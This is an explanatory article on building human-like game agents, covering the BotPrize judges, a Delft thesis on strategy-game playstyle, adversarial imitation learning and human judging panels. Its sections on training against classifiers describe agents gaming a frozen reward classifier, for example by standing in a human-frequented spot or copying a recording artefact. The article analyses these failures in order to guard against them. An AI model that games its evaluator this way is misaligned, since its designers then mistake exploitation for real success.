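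The same contest offers some evidence about expertise. Even, Bosser and Buche compared the ten best judges, who were right about all four opponents, with the ten worst, who were right about at most one. The best judges tended to play shooters and action games, and 60 per cent of them had played against bots, compared with 40 per cent of the worst.

Much of this difference between judges could be luck. If each verdict added or subtracted one point, the published averages imply that judges were right about people 69 per cent of the time and about the three bots 60 to 67 per cent of the time. If all sixty judges had these same chances, about 11 would get all four verdicts right and about 8 would get one or none right. The actual number was ten in each group, so four verdicts are too few to identify an expert. Judges' accuracy had a statistically significant link with the type of game they played,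 but not with how often they played.

The judges' reactions are more persuasive. Some newcomers were startled when opponents began jumping as soon as they were spotted. Experienced players know that people do this to make themselves harder to hit, yet BotPrize judges had listed frequent jumping among the habits they considered bot-like. To satisfy the newcomers, a developer would have to remove a habit that real players have.

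### A human playstyle that players did not notice

Making an agent statistically more human-like may not help if people judge it by their expectations. *Human-like AI in Strategy Games* (van Ham, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this. Van Ham built a game in which two players recruit pikemen, archers, knights and battering rams, collect gold and try to destroy each other's tower.

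He summarised each player's style as shares of aggressiveness, management and exploration. Aggressiveness, for example, combined how often units moved forward, how often they attacked and how short the gaps between attacks were. He used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for how much people vary, to measure how far each agent's style was from people's. For a single measure, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If people's aggressiveness averaged 40 per cent with a standard deviation of 10, an agent at 70 per cent would be at a distance of 3.

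One opponent followed fixed rules. The other two used reinforcement learning and split their decisions into two or three layers, such as choosing a strategy for each unit and then its target. None of them trained on human games. Twenty-seven people each played three games against one of the opponents and rated it after every game.

| | Rule-based | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from human playstyle | 3.0 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
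| Share of possible attacks on units it made (people: 78%) | 91% | 78% | 87% |

The learned agents were much closer to the human style, but players did not rate them as significantly more human-like. An opponent's distance from the human style also did not predict its rating. The best predictors were how intelligent and how fair the opponent seemed, which together accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings.

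With about nine people per opponent, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The measure of style is also coarse. Its three shares always add up to 1, so two numbers describe a whole game, and a player busy defending a tower may never notice them. Nobody rated a human opponent, so we don't know how high a person would have scored. Van Ham proposes studying shorter-term tactics and individual actions next.

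Every opponent that players rated clearly unfair had made more of its possible attacks than the average person did. An opponent that never misses an opportunity may seem unfair for the same reason that perfect aim does. However, the relationship between attack rate and perceived unfairness was weak, and many equally relentless opponents received good ratings.

The link with intelligence contrasts with the first BotPrize, where judges sometimes refused to believe a person could be so skilled. Both results make sense if people compared their opponents with the bots they knew. Shooter players expect bots to aim perfectly, so great skill makes them suspicious. Strategy players are used to predictable computer opponents, so an intelligent plan probably suggests a person.

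### Training an agent to satisfy a classifier

Milani and colleagues used the judges only to test their finished agent. A designer could instead give the agent a reward whenever a classifier labels its behaviour human. The designer would then not have to list faults such as shaking or hitting walls.

Devlin and colleagues advise against using their classifiers in this way, because an agent can learn to exploit a classifier that never changes. For example, their most accurate classifier labels each position separately, so an agent could find a spot that human players often crossed and the earlier agents avoided, and stand there. The classifier would then label every position, and therefore the whole run, as human, although no player would behave like that.

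A classifier may also learn patterns that come only from how the recordings were made. The human players stood still for a few seconds at the end of each run. A classifier trained on uncut recordings could learn to treat this pause as a sign of a human player, and an agent rewarded by it would learn to pause too.

The classifiers' poor results on pairs of agents are also a problem for training. An agent improves in small steps, so its reward has to show which of two imperfect versions looks more human, and none of the six classifiers could do this reliably.

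### Adversarial imitation learning

*Adversarial imitation learning* deals with the unchanging classifier by training the classifier and the agent in turn. In this method the classifier is called the *discriminator*. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays with its current policy, and the program records what it does.
2. The discriminator trains on human recordings and the agent's latest behaviour, and learns to tell them apart.
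3. The agent trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward that is higher the more probable the discriminator considers it that a person produced the behaviour.

As the agent improves, the discriminator has to find the differences that remain. Ideally, training ends when it can find none.

Suppose people choose an action with frequency *h* and the agent chooses it with frequency *g*. If the discriminator sees equal amounts of both, the best estimate it can give of the probability that a person produced the action is

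*D* = *h* / (*h* + *g*)

One common reward is ln[*D*/(1 − *D*)], which then equals ln(*h*/*g*). It is positive for actions the agent takes less often than people do, and negative for those it takes more often. The agent's average reward is Σ *g* ln(*h*/*g*), the negative of the KL divergence from human behaviour. The agent therefore reduces the same quantity that piKL penalises, but it learns the comparison from examples and needs no separate model of human choices.

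In a hypothetical example, people pass a pillar on the left 70 per cent of the time and on the right 30 per cent. The table gives the discriminator's estimates and the rewards for three agents.

| Agent goes left | *D* for left | *D* for right | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.78 | 0.27 | 1.25 | −0.98 |
| 95% | 0.42 | 0.86 | −0.31 | 1.79 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

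An agent that starts by going left 20 per cent of the time gets more reward for going left, so it does so more often. If the designer froze the discriminator at this point, the agent would end up going left every time, which people don't do. Retraining the discriminator makes the reward for going left negative once the agent goes left too often. At 70 per cent, both directions give the same reward. Both networks have to change gradually, or the agent could keep alternating between going left too often and too rarely.

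### What retraining cannot correct

Retraining removes the incentive to exaggerate a human habit, but only for behaviour the discriminator can observe. If the discriminator receives only the character's positions, the agent can follow human-like routes while whipping the camera from side to side. More training would not help, because the positions contain no information about the camera. Similarly, a discriminator that receives only short stretches of play cannot detect repetition over a longer period.

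The jittering bodies in *ASE* are an example of a related failure. Their controller had learned to satisfy a discriminator through adversarial imitation, but this did not ensure natural movement once another network was commanding it to complete its own task.

Games may be even harder. Devlin and colleagues wrote in 2021 that adversarial imitation had not yet performed well enough on complex tasks and human-like behaviour, and that many studies had tested it by having agents imitate other programs instead of people.

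### Keeping a separate panel

Another safeguard is to have people judge the finished agent and never use their verdicts as its reward. These judges can object to something the classifier could not observe or the designer did not think to measure.

Research from 2025 and 2026 gives this some support. In the Delft study, the distance from human play fell by more than two thirds, which would have looked like a clear success without the players' ratings. But the panels that judged the MAQ and HiMAQ agents broadly agreed with the distance measures that macro actions helped. Human judgments can therefore confirm a measure or cast doubt on it. However, none of these agents were trained to improve the measures used to evaluate them, so the studies do not show how well a panel would catch an agent that had learned to exploit a classifier.

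They provide even less evidence about retraining, because none of them trained an agent against a classifier. A direct test would train one agent against a frozen classifier and another against a retrained one, then show both to new judges. The argument for retraining is sound in simple cases like the pillar, but these studies don't show how much it helps in a full game.

A panel of judges also loses its independence if designers keep revising the agent in response to the judges' comments. The designers then select whatever these judges accept under these conditions, much as training selects whatever a classifier accepts, but more slowly. New judges would help, but they might share the old ones' expectations. It would be safer to change the task as well, for instance by using short videos first and then full matches in which nobody has been asked to look for a bot.
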